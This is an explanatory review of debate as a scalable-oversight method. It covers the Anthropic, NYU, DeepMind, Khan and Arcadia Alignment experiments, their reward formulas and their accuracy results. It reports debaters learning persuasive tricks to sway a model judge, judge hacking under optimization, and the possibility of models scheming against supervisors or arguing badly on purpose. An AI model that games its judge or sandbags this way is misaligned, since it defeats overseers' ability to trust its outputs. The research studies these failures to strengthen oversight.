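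A debater in this format can try to rebut the points it expects, but it can't respond to what its opponent wrote. The experiment therefore barely tests the central claim of the 2018 proposal, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. It tests a weaker claim, that a judge does better after reading the best case for each answer. Hiding the opponent's text also makes debate a game of hidden information, in which self-play can oscillate.

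The debaters didn't choose their answers either, as they would have in the original game, so the experiment could measure only the judge's accuracy. A single model wrote both arguments, which meant that half of its training examples came from defending a wrong answer. Julian Michael made a similar point about this line of work in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024), saying that the experiments had made supervisors more accurate, while the goal is to train more accurate models.

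### The two training signals

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. After the judge has read a debate, the relevant tokens are the letters A and B. If their logits are *z*A and *z*B, the rewards are

*r*A = *z*A − *z*B

*r*B = *z*B − *z*A

The rewards always sum to zero. If A and B are the only options, the judge's probability for A is σ(*z*A − *z*B), where σ is the logistic function from the previous section. A debater therefore receives a reward of 0 if the judge gives its side a probability of 50%, 1.1 for 75%, 2.9 for 95% and 4.6 for 99%.

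This reward gives a debater more information than a plain win or loss, since it can learn from small changes in the judge's confidence even when it would have won anyway. But it also rewards raising the judge's confidence for its own sake. A debater gets more reward for moving the judge from 95% to 99% than from 50% to 75%, although only the second change can help an undecided judge.

Each debate supplied two training examples for the same model, one for each side. Radhakrishnan at first added a bonus from a preference model, which predicts how much people would like a response. With the bonus, the rewards no longer summed to zero, but the equilibria were still those of a zero-sum game because each player's bonus depended only on its own argument. Later runs gave similar results without the bonus.

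Unlike the debaters, the judge was trained by supervised learning, which requires an answer key. On a random share of the debates, it learned to predict the correct answer from the question, the options and the two arguments. Radhakrishnan also trained a "blind" judge on the same questions and answers but without the arguments.

In early experiments, when the judge was not training alongside the debater, the debater learned stylistic habits that the judge found persuasive, such as opening its case for the wrong answer by conceding that the other choice might look correct "at first glance". Radhakrishnan reported that the problem went away once the judge trained in parallel. This makes sense because a judge with an answer key can learn to treat a phrase as a warning if it mostly introduces wrong answers.

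### What improved

Radhakrishnan tested the judges on 500 questions held out from training.

| Training step | Judge that reads the debate | Blind judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 points |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 points |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 points |

The blind judge, which saw neither the story nor the arguments, did surprisingly well. The human judges in the study by Michael and colleagues began 91% of debates with estimates near chance, between 45% and 55%, although that study used only hard questions about fiction. Claude 2 may have recognized some of the stories, many of which are freely available online, or noticed that the wrong options sounded less plausible. The arguments added only about 6 points to accuracy at the start and 11 at the end.

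If the judge had improved by memorizing answers, the blind judge should have improved too, and it didn't. This suggests that the judge learned something about weighing arguments, but it could instead have learned parts of the stories' plots from quotations in the training debates. The 500 test questions and 1,586 training questions add up to exactly the size of QuALITY's development set, which covers only 115 texts. If the questions came from that set, a random split would have put questions about the same stories in both groups. The blind judge never saw the quotations, so its lack of improvement doesn't rule this out.

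The figures also have some sampling error. The standard error for a single pass through 500 questions is about 1.9 points, so the gain between steps 0 and 25 could be due to chance. The total gain of 4.6 points is less likely to be, because each figure averages over debaters of many different strengths.

The debaters also improved. Their Elo ratings rose with training and with best-of-N sampling, which means writing *N* arguments and keeping the one the judge finds most convincing. Bowman put the improvement at about 100 points, enough to beat an unoptimized debater in 64% of debates. Radhakrishnan read about 30 debates without knowing which version of the model had written them, and found that the arguments and the choice of evidence had generally improved.

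Bowman was encouraged that the system as a whole became more accurate while its dishonest side became more effective. The rise in accuracy from 73.1% to 77.7% came from changes in the judge, since all three accuracy figures average over the same pool of debaters. When Radhakrishnan held the judge fixed and compared debaters of different strengths, stronger debaters brought no clear gain in accuracy. Radhakrishnan thought the models' limited ability was a more likely explanation than a flaw in debate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) did later find a gain of 4 points on the same task with a fixed judge, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*.

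In the 2023 experiment, the implicit curriculum made the debater better at winning, as the rise in Elo showed, but it didn't clearly improve accuracy. The judge also had a curriculum, because it practiced on arguments from an improving debater, but it could learn from them only because it had the answer key. The experiment doesn't show whether the judge's gains depended on the debater improving, since a judge trained for just as long on the original debater's arguments might have gained as much.

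### When one debater is stronger

Those accuracy figures come from debates between equally strong debaters. When Radhakrishnan paired debaters of different strengths, accuracy depended heavily on which side the stronger debater argued. The judge from step 50 handled these mismatches better than the untrained judge, but still had much room to improve.

By a rough calculation, the skill the debater gained through optimization would cancel the benefit of reading the debate if only the wrong side had it. An accuracy of 77.7% is equivalent to a lead of about 217 Elo points for the correct side. If the wrong side has that extra skill, about 100 points, and the two effects simply add, the lead shrinks to 117 points and accuracy falls to about 66%, no better than the blind judge's.

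Self-play prevents this mismatch by using copies of one model. But a copy can be better at defending false answers than true ones, or a model could deliberately argue badly so that the correct side loses. Radhakrishnan's proposed next steps included testing debate on the assumption that the models are already scheming against their supervisors.

### Where nobody has the answers

The remedy that worked in this experiment required knowing the correct answers. Irving and colleagues kept the judge fixed in their digit experiment for that reason. Kenton and colleagues made the same choice in 2026, reasoning that if the correct answers were available, developers would use them directly instead of relying on a model's verdicts. On the QuALITY questions, researchers could have used the answer key to train a model to answer correctly without any debate. Training a judge this way is therefore useful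 for oversight only if the judge's skill carries over to questions that have no key.

Radhakrishnan proposed to test this by first training a debater and a judge together on many tasks with known answers. Researchers would then freeze the judge and use self-play to train a separate debater against that judge on a new task. They would know the answers to the new task but use them only for scoring. If the judge became reliably accurate as the debater improved, that would be evidence of transfer. Bowman described a similar plan, with extensive training wherever people can check the answers, and called transfer to much harder fields "a big open question."

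The blind judge's failure to improve is some reason for optimism, because it suggests that the judge learned more than a list of answers. But freezing the judge recreates the conditions in which the debater learned to write "at first glance". The judge may still recognize that trick, but the debater can look for new ones, and there will be no answer key to check them against. The evidence would also be different. Bowman suggested that debaters in other fields could cite scientific papers or supply code for the judge to run, and practice with quotations from short stories may not prepare a judge to assess either.

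Bowman raised the possibility that people have blind spots, types of argument that they would keep misjudging even with unlimited feedback. If so, a debater could exploit the same weakness throughout training, whether or not the field has an answer key. A small set of expert-checked questions in the new field could at least reveal that the judge was failing, even if the set was too small to retrain it. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues still listed transfer to questions without checkable answers as the most critical open problem for debate.

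## New York University's 2024 self-play training

A year after Anthropic's experiment, Arnesen and two colleagues at New York University trained a much smaller model to debate before a fixed judge. As the debater improved, the judge's accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points. They were the first to report such a gain from training debaters, and they didn't use the correct answers to train either the debater or the judge. They also compared debate with stronger forms of consultancy than earlier studies had used. The results suggest that most of debate's advantage came from letting the judge see both sides, rather than from the debaters' replies to each other.

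### A judge that learned from human verdicts

The task was much the same as Radhakrishnan's, with a story hidden from the judge, but all the questions came from QuALITY's hard subset. Each debater now spoke twice. They wrote their openings without seeing each other's, but read both before writing their second speeches, so they could reply.

The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, had two faults as a source of rewards. It was overconfident, and it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants defend the right answer in only half their sessions. This tendency to agree does little harm in a debate, where the judge can't side with both debaters, but it would have made consultancy an easy baseline for debate to beat.

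Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned the judge model on 851 debates and 760 consultancies from the studies by Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues. It learned to predict the human judge's verdict and confidence in each one, even though roughly 10% of those verdicts may have been wrong. After training, its confidence was much closer to its accuracy. This kind of training could in principle extend to questions that have no answer key, because people can still give verdicts on them. However, a judge trained this way may also learn people's mistakes.

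### Scoring a speech by what happens later

The debater was Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, it opened with "Ladies and gentlemen, esteemed judge" and quoted nothing from the story. The researchers first fine-tuned it to imitate 2,574 speeches by human debaters and GPT-4-Turbo, then used the resulting model as the starting point for self-play.

The judge gives its verdict only after four speeches, which makes it hard to tell which speech deserves the credit. Arnesen and colleagues dealt with this by branching each debate:

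1. The model plays both sides, and the experimenters pick one side as the target.
2. The target writes two versions of its opening and the opponent writes one, which gives two versions of the debate.
3. In each version, the target writes two second speeches and the opponent writes one. There are now four complete debates.
4. The judge reads all four and gives its confidence in the target's answer. A second speech is worth the confidence in the one debate that contains it, and an opening is worth the average over its two debates.

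If the first opening leads to confidences of 80% and 60%, and the second to 50% and 30%, the openings score the averages, 70% and 40%. The branching gives the model three pairs of speeches to learn from, one of openings and two of second speeches. Each side is the target once per question, so 1,252 questions yield 7,512 pairs.

### The training objective

The researchers trained on these pairs with a modified form of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that makes a language model more likely to produce the better of two outputs. Let π(*y*) be the probability that the model in training gives to a speech *y*, and π₀(*y*) the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. DPO treats

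*r*(*y*) = β log[π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)]

as the model's own score for the speech. The score is positive if training has made the speech more likely. The model's implied probability that speech 1 is better than speech 2 is σ(*r*(*y*₁) − *r*(*y*₂)), where σ is again the logistic function. If speech 1 was in fact the better one, standard DPO pushes this probability towards 1. A larger β lets the model express the same preference while staying closer to its starting point.

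Standard DPO uses only the information that one speech was better. The judge's confidence also shows by how much, so Arnesen and colleagues set a target probability of

*P* = σ(γ(*C*₁ − *C*₂))

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the two speeches' scores and γ is 7 for debate. Training then brings the implied probability close to *P*. For the openings that scored 70% and 40%, the target is 0.89. For two speeches that scored 55% and 50%, it is only 0.59. With the value of β they used, 0.5, a perfect match would multiply the odds of the better speech relative to the worse one by about 67 in the first case and 2 in the second. Standard DPO would keep pushing both pairs apart, even though a 5-point difference could easily be noise in the judge's confidence. The full objective also includes a small term that directly raises the probability of the better speech.

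Because the reward is the judge's confidence itself, moving the judge from 50% to 75% adds 0.25 to the reward, while moving it from 95% to 99% adds 0.04. Radhakrishnan's logit reward gave a larger reward for the second change. In a trial with one round of training, a debater trained on logits won 42% of its debates against one trained on plain confidence, but won 71% against one trained with standard DPO.

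The self-play lasted two rounds. In the first, the starting model debated itself to produce a set of pairs, which the researchers used to train an improved model. The improved model then debated itself to produce a second set, and the researchers went back to the starting model and trained it on both sets together. The opponent improved only once, so there was very little implicit curriculum.

### The gain in accuracy

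Arnesen and colleagues tested checkpoints from the final round on 433 questions. To measure skill, they had the checkpoints debate each other twice on every question, swapping sides, and gave the win to the model with the higher average confidence. The resulting Elo ratings imply win rates against an average checkpoint of 31% for the starting model and 67% for the fully trained one. The trained model beat the starting model 82.5% of the time, a lead of about 270 Elo points. Anthropic's debater had gained about 100. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because averaging over both sides removes some luck from each match, but a larger gain in skill may be one reason why an effect on accuracy appeared here and not in 2023.

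The researchers measured judge accuracy by having each checkpoint debate a copy of itself. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained model than with the starting model (*p* < 10⁻⁶, meaning that chance alone would produce a result this strong less than once in a million times). An accuracy estimate from a single pass through 433 questions has a standard error of about 2 points, so a *p*-value this small must come from many more debates than one pass per model. The *p*-value doesn't measure how much the gain would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

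Most of what the debater learned seems to have helped it equally whether it argued for the correct or the incorrect answer. If accuracy rose from 75% to 79%, for example, the correct side's lead grew by about 40 Elo points, from 190 to 230, while the debater itself gained roughly 270.

Training a consultant in the same way did not clearly improve the judge's accuracy. The judge believed the starting consultant 36% of the time and the fully trained one about 50%. Since accuracy hardly changed, the consultant must have become more convincing by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong.

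### Where debate's advantage came from

Debate differs in several ways at once from ordinary consultancy, which Arnesen and colleagues call single consultancy, so they added two intermediate conditions. In ensembled consultancy, each answer has its own consultant, the judge assesses the two cases separately, and the experimenters average the results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together. Both conditions use the model trained for single consultancy, and the consultants never see each other's arguments.

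Averaging helps because it cancels a judge's general tendency to accept or reject consultants' arguments. Suppose the judge gives A a 70% probability when the consultant defends A, and gives B an 80% probability, leaving 20% for A, when the consultant defends B. In single consultancy, the judge would accept both answers and be wrong once. The average puts the probability of A at (0.70 + 0.20)/2, or 45%, so the judge picks B.

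The accuracies below are averages over all checkpoints. The "easier" questions are the 66% on which the starting model chose the correct option when asked which one it wanted to defend.

| Protocol | What the judge reads | All questions | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side's case | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Both cases, separately | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
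| Double consultancy | Both cases, together | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | Both cases, with replies | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate beat single consultancy by 9 points, but 7 of those points did not depend on the two sides interacting. Showing the judge a case for each answer added 4 points, and having the judge compare the cases directly added 3 more. Comparing debate only with single consultancy can therefore overstate the benefit of debaters' replies, because some of the gain comes from showing the judge two arguments.

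The remaining 2 points came mostly from the harder questions, on which the starting model would have defended the wrong answer if given the choice. The judge still got almost two thirds of these right. This is encouraging because it means debates could lead a judge to answers that the debater itself would not have given. But the starting model had trained to defend answers rather than choose them, and the judge may have guessed some answers correctly on its own. Anthropic's blind judge was right about 67% of the time without reading any arguments, although not all of its questions were hard.

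### Little sign of refutation

Unlike the models in double consultancy, debaters can reply to each other and have trained to win when the judge also reads an opposing case. To separate the effects of these two differences, Arnesen and colleagues trained new models that spoke only once. Without replies, a debate looks exactly like a double consultancy to the judge, so any difference in results must come from how the models trained.

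Judges were as accurate with one speech per side as with two. They were also equally accurate with the debate and consultancy models at the start of training. In the second half of training, however, every debate checkpoint led to more accurate verdicts than every consultancy checkpoint, and the differences were significant for all but the last consultancy checkpoint. The extra 2 points in the main experiment therefore probably came from training against an opponent rather than from the chance to answer one.

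Either the debaters were bad at refutation or the judge made no use of it. Some of the refutation in the published transcripts is very bad. In one transcript, the debaters argue over whether a man wanted to ask his girlfriend to live with him for a while or to marry him forever. Debater B quotes the man's rehearsed proposal that he will need "a wife for at least a year or two". Debater A replies that this quotation does not appear in the story, although the program had verified it, and then gives the same words as the correct version.

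Replies may not matter with larger models either. Elasky and colleagues, using an extended version of Arnesen's code, found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to the accuracy of verdicts with much stronger models. They measured only accuracy, and noted that replies might still be useful during training. They also found that adding a second consultant on programming problems was not enough to match debate. Unlike in double consultancy, however, each consultant defended its own solution, so the judge was not guaranteed to hear a case against the proposed answer.

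The 2024 debaters barely benefited from the chance to refute lies, so their success does little to support the central claim of the 2018 proposal. It suggests instead that debaters may learn to make better cases when the judge will also see a rival case.

### What the debaters learned to do

The fully trained debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than the starting model's. This is desirable because the judge can trust verified quotations. The trained consultant quoted 70% fewer words, although the amount varied so much that this trend was barely significant. In its second speech, 98% of the material it quoted had already appeared in its first. In one published transcript, it puts its quotations in ordinary quotation marks with labels such as "Quote 1", without the tags that mark a verified quotation.

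Having an opponent could explain the difference, because an unsupported assertion looks weaker next to a rival's verified evidence, and a lone consultant has no rival. But in the debate about the proposal, trained Debater B ends both speeches with a long verified passage in which the man kicks a broken elevator door, which has no bearing on what he wanted to ask. If the judge tends to trust speeches that contain quotations, some quotations may win votes without strengthening the argument.

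Quotations also let the judge read more of the hidden story, so the accuracy gain could come partly from this extra text rather than from the debaters' arguments. Debaters could not help in this way on a task where the judge already has all the information.

### A second judge as a test for hacking

Judge hacking often depends on the peculiarities of one judge, so researchers can test for it without an answer key. They can show arguments from models trained against one judge to a different judge and see whether the improvement persists. Better evidence should persuade both judges, but a phrase that happens to sway the first may not sway the second.

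Arnesen and colleagues used GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, as the second judge, without fine-tuning it. The debate checkpoints' win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, so a debater that did better with one judge almost always did better with the other. For the consultants, the correlation was only 0.51. Arnesen and colleagues concluded that debaters may be learning more generally useful ways of arguing, while consultants learn whatever convinces the judge they train with.

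The contrast supports the idea that an opponent discourages tricks that work on only one judge, but it is weaker evidence than it appears from the two numbers. A judge's general tendency to agree with a speaker cancels out when two debaters compete, but it raises a consultant's win rate. The researchers had trained this tendency out of the first judge but did nothing about it in GPT-4o. If GPT-4o believed most consultants anyway, it would be poor at telling good ones from bad ones, and the correlation would be low even if the consultants had learned no tricks. A correlation also doesn't measure the size of an improvement, so it could be 0.98 even if win rates improved only half as much with the second judge.

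The choice of second judge matters too. Two models from the same company may well share weaknesses, since even the different model families on Kohli's panel did. Some judges are also much easier to fool than others. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models, without opponents, to make a fixed judge accept their solutions to school mathematics problems. With judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers rose by 37% of the maximum possible increase for a Qwen judge, 67% for a Llama judge and 85% for an OLMo judge. A second judge from a different family would therefore be a more demanding test than GPT-4o.

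Testing the arguments on a second judge would still miss errors that many judges overlook. One wrong solution that the Qwen judge accepted was correct up to the last line, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. That mistake isn't tailored to Qwen, and another judge could miss it too. Failure with a second judge is a good reason to suspect hacking, but arguments that persuade both judges may be exploiting a weakness they share. The stronger evidence against hacking in the 2024 experiment is that judge accuracy rose, which the researchers could establish only because they had an answer key.

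### A small model with a story to quote

The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was a much stronger model than the debater, Llama-3-8B, whose only advantage was access to the story. This is roughly the reverse of the situation debate is meant for, and such a judge may resist tricks that would work on a judge weaker than the debaters. Arnesen and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models might also find strategies that their debaters couldn't, such as obfuscated arguments, which are chains of reasoning so long and complicated that an honest opponent can't point to the flaw in a few words. Each side gave only two speeches, which left little room for such arguments.

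As in Anthropic's experiment, the debaters didn't choose their answers, so the main results could measure only the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues later stopped assigning sides and had their model produce its own solutions, which makes it possible to see whether training improves the answers themselves.

In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael said that models still weren't very good at debating or judging, and that competitive results would probably take as much human feedback and investment as companies already put into reinforcement learning from human feedback. Michael also said that on a hard question, a model may produce two wrong answers, and the judge then has to choose between them in a way that still moves training in the right direction. The 2024 design avoids this problem by always making one of the two options correct.

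## Experiments that judge debates without training the debaters

Training runs like those at Anthropic and New York University are expensive, and a poor result may come from the training settings rather than from debate. Most experiments therefore leave the debaters' weights unchanged. Researchers prompt existing models to debate, often keep the best of several attempts at each argument, and measure how well a judge does. Such tests can cheaply identify tasks where debate helps a judge and expose a judge's weaknesses. But the debaters learn nothing from winning, so the tests provide only limited evidence about how training on thousands of rewarded games would change the results.

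### Best-of-N as a stand-in for training

Best-of-N sampling generates *N* outputs and keeps the one a scorer rates highest. When the scorer is the judge, or a model that imitates the judge, the selected outputs shift towards whatever wins the judge's verdict, as they would in training. The method also works on commercial models whose weights researchers can't change.

The usual measure of this shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if selection changes nothing, and it grows as the selected outputs become less typical of the original model. For best-of-N it is about

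log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*

which is 1.4 for *N* = 10 and 1.8 for *N* = 16. Reaching 10 would take about 60,000 samples for every answer. Training can go further because each update starts from the model that the last one produced.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared best-of-N with reinforcement learning when both pursued the score of an imperfect reward model, which predicts how much people will like a response. A fixed "gold" model stood in for people's real preferences. Under best-of-N, the gold score followed

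*R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, α is the initial rate of improvement and β reflects the damage from the scorer's errors. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and then falls, even though the imperfect score keeps rising. Reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence to reach the same point, but the relationship between the two scores was similar.

This similarity is the main reason to use best-of-N to predict the effects of training. If accuracy already falls as *N* goes from 1 to 10, training against the same judge will probably lower it further. If accuracy is still rising at *N* = 10, it may peak only under stronger optimization than best-of-N can provide.

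Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, linked the useful amount of optimization to the data behind the scorer. They proved that the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

*K* is the KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons that trained the scorer, σ is the spread in true quality, and *p* is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* passes the logarithm in the formula, further optimization can't raise this limit. The formula fitted experiments with best-of-N and with direct reweighting of the outputs. Random errors in the comparisons don't change its form, but the theory doesn't cover a judge who consistently falls for the same trick.

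Best-of-N can miss such a trick if the starting model almost never uses it. A trick that appears in one argument in 1,000 has a 1.6% chance of appearing among 16 samples. In 100,000 training games, it would appear about 100 times, and each win would make it more common.

Best-of-N also starts over on every question. If an empty phrase wins one debate, the model is no more likely to use it in the next. Training, by contrast, reinforces any habit that wins on many questions, such as the "at first glance" opening that Anthropic's debater learned. And because neither player improves from one debate to the next, best-of-N has no implicit curriculum.

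### Separate ratings for the correct and incorrect sides

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues used best-of-N to study what happens as debaters become more persuasive. Their debaters argued for three rounds about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't read. In each round, a debater wrote up to 32 versions of its argument, and a copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which couldn't read the story either, estimated how likely each version was to win.

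Both debaters wrote at the same time, so the scorer compared each candidate argument with a placeholder in which the opponent merely asserted that its answer was better. Almost any argument beats that placeholder, and in one published example the scorer gave two candidates a 99.98% and a 95% chance of winning. The debaters were therefore selecting arguments that looked convincing on their own, which may not be the ones that best withstand a reply.

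With the best of 16 arguments, debate clearly improved the judges' accuracy:

| | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time. Consultants defended each answer equally often, so the 54% accuracy for consultancy means that the model judge accepted correct consultants only 8 percentage points more often than incorrect ones.

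To measure the truth advantage, Khan and colleagues treated each debater as two players, one that always defends the correct answer and one that always defends the wrong one, and gave each player its own Elo rating. A debater's truth advantage is its rating when defending the correct answer minus its rating when defending the wrong one. When a debater faces a copy of itself, an advantage of 200 points gives the correct side a 76% chance of winning.

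In a tournament of 20 debaters built from four models, debaters earned higher ratings when arguing for the correct answer than for the incorrect one, and the gap grew with their overall persuasiveness. Judges were also more accurate, on other questions, when the debaters were more persuasive. For this task and these models, the results support the 2018 proposal's central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

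These results don't show that the pursuit of wins caused the whole increase. The best predictor of a debater's rating was which model it used, and a stronger model may understand the story better. Comparing different values of *N* for the same model is closer to training because the model's knowledge stays the same. These comparisons also favored debate. As *N* rose, accuracy increased with debate but fell with consultancy, because selection helped consultants more when they were defending the wrong answer.

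All the debaters had also been through training that encourages honesty. When assigned a wrong answer, they often conceded, even when the prompt told them not to. A concession reveals the correct answer to the judge, which makes debate look more accurate. Khan and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing prompts to raise Elo ratings rather than accuracy. Self-play would penalize concessions directly, so it could remove whatever part of the truth advantage comes from a reluctance to lie. Best-of-N can't show how large that part is if the starting model rarely produces a skillful lie.

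### Removing easy ways to win

Khan and colleagues also had to stop debaters from winning by writing more. GPT-4-Turbo preferred longer arguments, and debaters' ratings rose as their word targets increased from 100 to 200 to 300. They therefore required arguments of 70 to 150 words and limited each transcript to 900 words. Consultants could write twice as much per turn, so judges read about the same amount under either protocol.

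The model judges also favored answers in particular positions, so each one judged every debate twice, with the answers swapped the second time. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes remained more than 98% confident when the swap reversed its verdict. A training reward based on the judge's confidence would reflect this bias unless the experimenters averaged over both orders.

The model judge was much more accurate when debaters could submit only quotations from the story than when it read quotations and arguments together. It did worst with arguments alone. On this task, the verified quotations seem to have helped the judge, while the debaters' arguments mostly helped the wrong side. This resembles the case in which rhetoric makes the truth harder to see, although the experiment doesn't show whether the arguments obscured the evidence or just made false answers more appealing.

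### What the human judges missed

The 88% for human judges comes from a test in which 21 people gave 953 verdicts, counting both debates and consultancies, on 47 questions. The people were slightly underconfident, whereas the model judges were overconfident. Keeping only debate verdicts with at least 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy on all the questions to between 95% and 98%. Letting the judges question the debaters made no difference.

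Khan and colleagues read every transcript in which a human judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 67% of these debates, the debater arguing for the correct answer had used the evidence poorly, often by leaving out a decisive quotation. In 25%, the judge had misread something or missed key evidence. A failure could have several causes. Self-play might fix poor quotation, and the training run by Arnesen and colleagues produced debaters that quoted more and judges that were more accurate.

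However, ratings from model judges only partly predict what works on people. Human judges were less accurate with two weaker debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo, as expected. But they got very similar results with the two weaker debaters, although the model judges had rated one 139 Elo points above the other. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also found a difference between human and model judges.

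### When the judge has the same information

A judge who can't read the story has to rely on the debaters, but debate is less useful when the judge already has all the information and lacks only the skill to use it. When Khan and colleagues used GPT-4 as both debater and judge, debate was less accurate than the best single-model method on nine of ten tests. Claude 2, a weaker judge, gained nothing from GPT-4's debates about general-knowledge questions.

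In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this more widely, using Gemini 1.5 Pro for the debaters on nine tasks with 128 questions each. Debate led to more accurate judgments than consultancy with assigned sides on every type of task, but that consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Comparing debate with the judge answering alone is a harder test.

On the five text-only tasks with no hidden information, GPT-3.5 did better as a judge with debate (*p* = 0.037), while Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant gain. Gemma 7B did worse, probably because it was too weak to follow the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was as capable as the debaters it was judging, also did worse.

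The truth advantage was positive for all five debaters that Kenton and colleagues rated, but on these tasks it did not clearly grow with overall persuasiveness. Best-of-4 sampling raised the debaters' Elo rating without significantly raising judge accuracy. The researchers called this a "mildly negative sign" for training. Their selection was weaker than in the 2024 QuALITY experiment, though, because they sampled fewer arguments and had the debater model, not the judge, choose among them.

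They suspected that their judges had learned to answer questions but not to assess debates. *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* supports this explanation. It reports gains without hidden information after its researchers fine-tuned the weak judges and chose questions of suitable difficulty.

Kenton and colleagues also tested a version of debate in which one debater defends the answer it would have chosen. Compared with a consultant who makes the same choice, this debater was less likely to convince the judge of a wrong answer, but also less likely to convince it of a correct one. Overall, weaker judges were less accurate with the debater than with the consultant. Lower accuracy does not necessarily make debate a worse source of rewards. On the tasks without hidden information, a judge who always agreed with the model's choice would have been 84%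 accurate, but the model would have learned nothing from its rewards.

### Searching over solutions, critiques and rebuttals

In 2026 a team at the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N to measure proposer accuracy instead of judge accuracy. They gave each player its own search:

1. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique.
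2. A weaker open model judges each combination with a single word, "yes" or "no". Its probability of "yes" is the proposer's chance of winning.
3. The selection works backwards. It favors rebuttals that raise the proposer's chance, then critiques that lower it, and finally the solutions that still score highest.
4. The researchers check how often the selected solutions are actually correct.

Let *J*(*a*, *c*, *r*) be the judge's probability of "yes" for solution *a*, critique *c* and rebuttal *r*. With unlimited selection, the proposer would choose the solution that achieves

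max*ₐ* min*_c* max*ᵣ* *J*(*a*, *c*, *r*)

This is the solution that survives its most damaging critique best, once it has the best available rebuttal.

The strength of selection is adjustable for each player. Suppose the 50 critiques of a solution are in order from the least damaging, rank 1, to the most damaging, rank 50. If the critic draws *m* of them at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the most damaging, then it uses the critique of rank *k* with probability

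(*k*/50)^*m* − ((*k* − 1)/50)^*m*

With *m* = 1, all critiques have equal weight, and the solution's score is their average. With *m* = 10, the most damaging critique has 18% of the weight and the ten most damaging have 89%.

The following invented example shows how this can change the chosen solution:

| | Judge alone | Score after each of three critiques | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
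| Wrong solution | 0.90 | 0.80, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Correct solution | 0.80 | 0.70, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

Without critiques, the judge prefers the wrong solution. Averaging over the critiques is enough to reverse this preference. Using only the most damaging critique widens the correct solution's lead, but the proposer would choose the correct solution with either method.

The real experiments had a similar pattern. The team chose 28 questions that Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly at most 60% of the time, drawn from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), miniF2F (theorems to prove in the formal language Lean) and ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles). Selecting solutions against the judge alone raised proposer accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles. On the programming and Lean questions, it led to judge hacking with no more than 20 samples, as the proposer won more often but became less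 accurate.

Adding a critic reduced the hacking on both, lowering the win rate and raising accuracy. Adding a rebuttal helped further on the programming problems and puzzles but hurt on the Lean proofs. Part of the benefit could have come from generating more text, so the researchers compared debate with giving the proposer a matching allowance of extra thinking. Debate did better on the programming problems and puzzles, but extra thinking did better on the Lean proofs.

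Selecting the critic for winning, rather than only prompting it, made no measurable difference to average accuracy on any of the three. This matters for self-play because its benefit is supposed to come from an opponent that keeps improving.

### Why a stronger critic may not have helped

Arcadia Alignment offers several explanations for the null result. Some questions may have been too easy, as accuracy was already close to its ceiling once the critic and rebuttal were in place. The proposer may also have had too few samples to find ways around an ordinary critic, leaving a better critic little to correct. Stronger selection also makes the estimates noisier, because the result depends on fewer critiques. With so few questions, the experiment could easily have missed a small improvement.

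The critics also had to respond without private reasoning. They often raised several mistaken objections before finding a real one, which gave the judge a reason to distrust them. Letting them think first might have made optimization more useful.

A follow-up comment on the Arcadia Alignment post reports that averaging over more critiques had a large benefit, while choosing the most damaging ones had little, except on programming problems with rebuttals. The ordinary critic was therefore a strong baseline, because its score could be averaged over 50 critiques of each solution. Few training runs could use that many, and a trained critic might be more useful when each solution gets only one critique.

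Results also varied between questions. On five of the ten programming problems, a stronger critic helped because it was better at finding an input on which a wrong solution failed. On another problem, even the strongest critic couldn't find such an input, and selection made accuracy worse. When the critic can't find a true objection, selecting for wins can only favor objections that sound better.

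One published example of success shows how close the two cases can be. The problem asks for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a network. Both critiques discuss a walk that starts at a center point with two neighbors, for which the proposer's formula gives 6 steps. The weaker critique also calculated 6 and found no error, which left the solution with a 59% chance of winning. The stronger critique calculated 4 and rejected the formula, which cut that chance to zero. The true average is 5, because the walk takes one step to the first neighbor, one step back, and then three more on average to reach the other. The solution was wrong, but the critique that defeated it had also miscalculated. Training on such verdicts would reward a confident counterexample whether or not its arithmetic was right.

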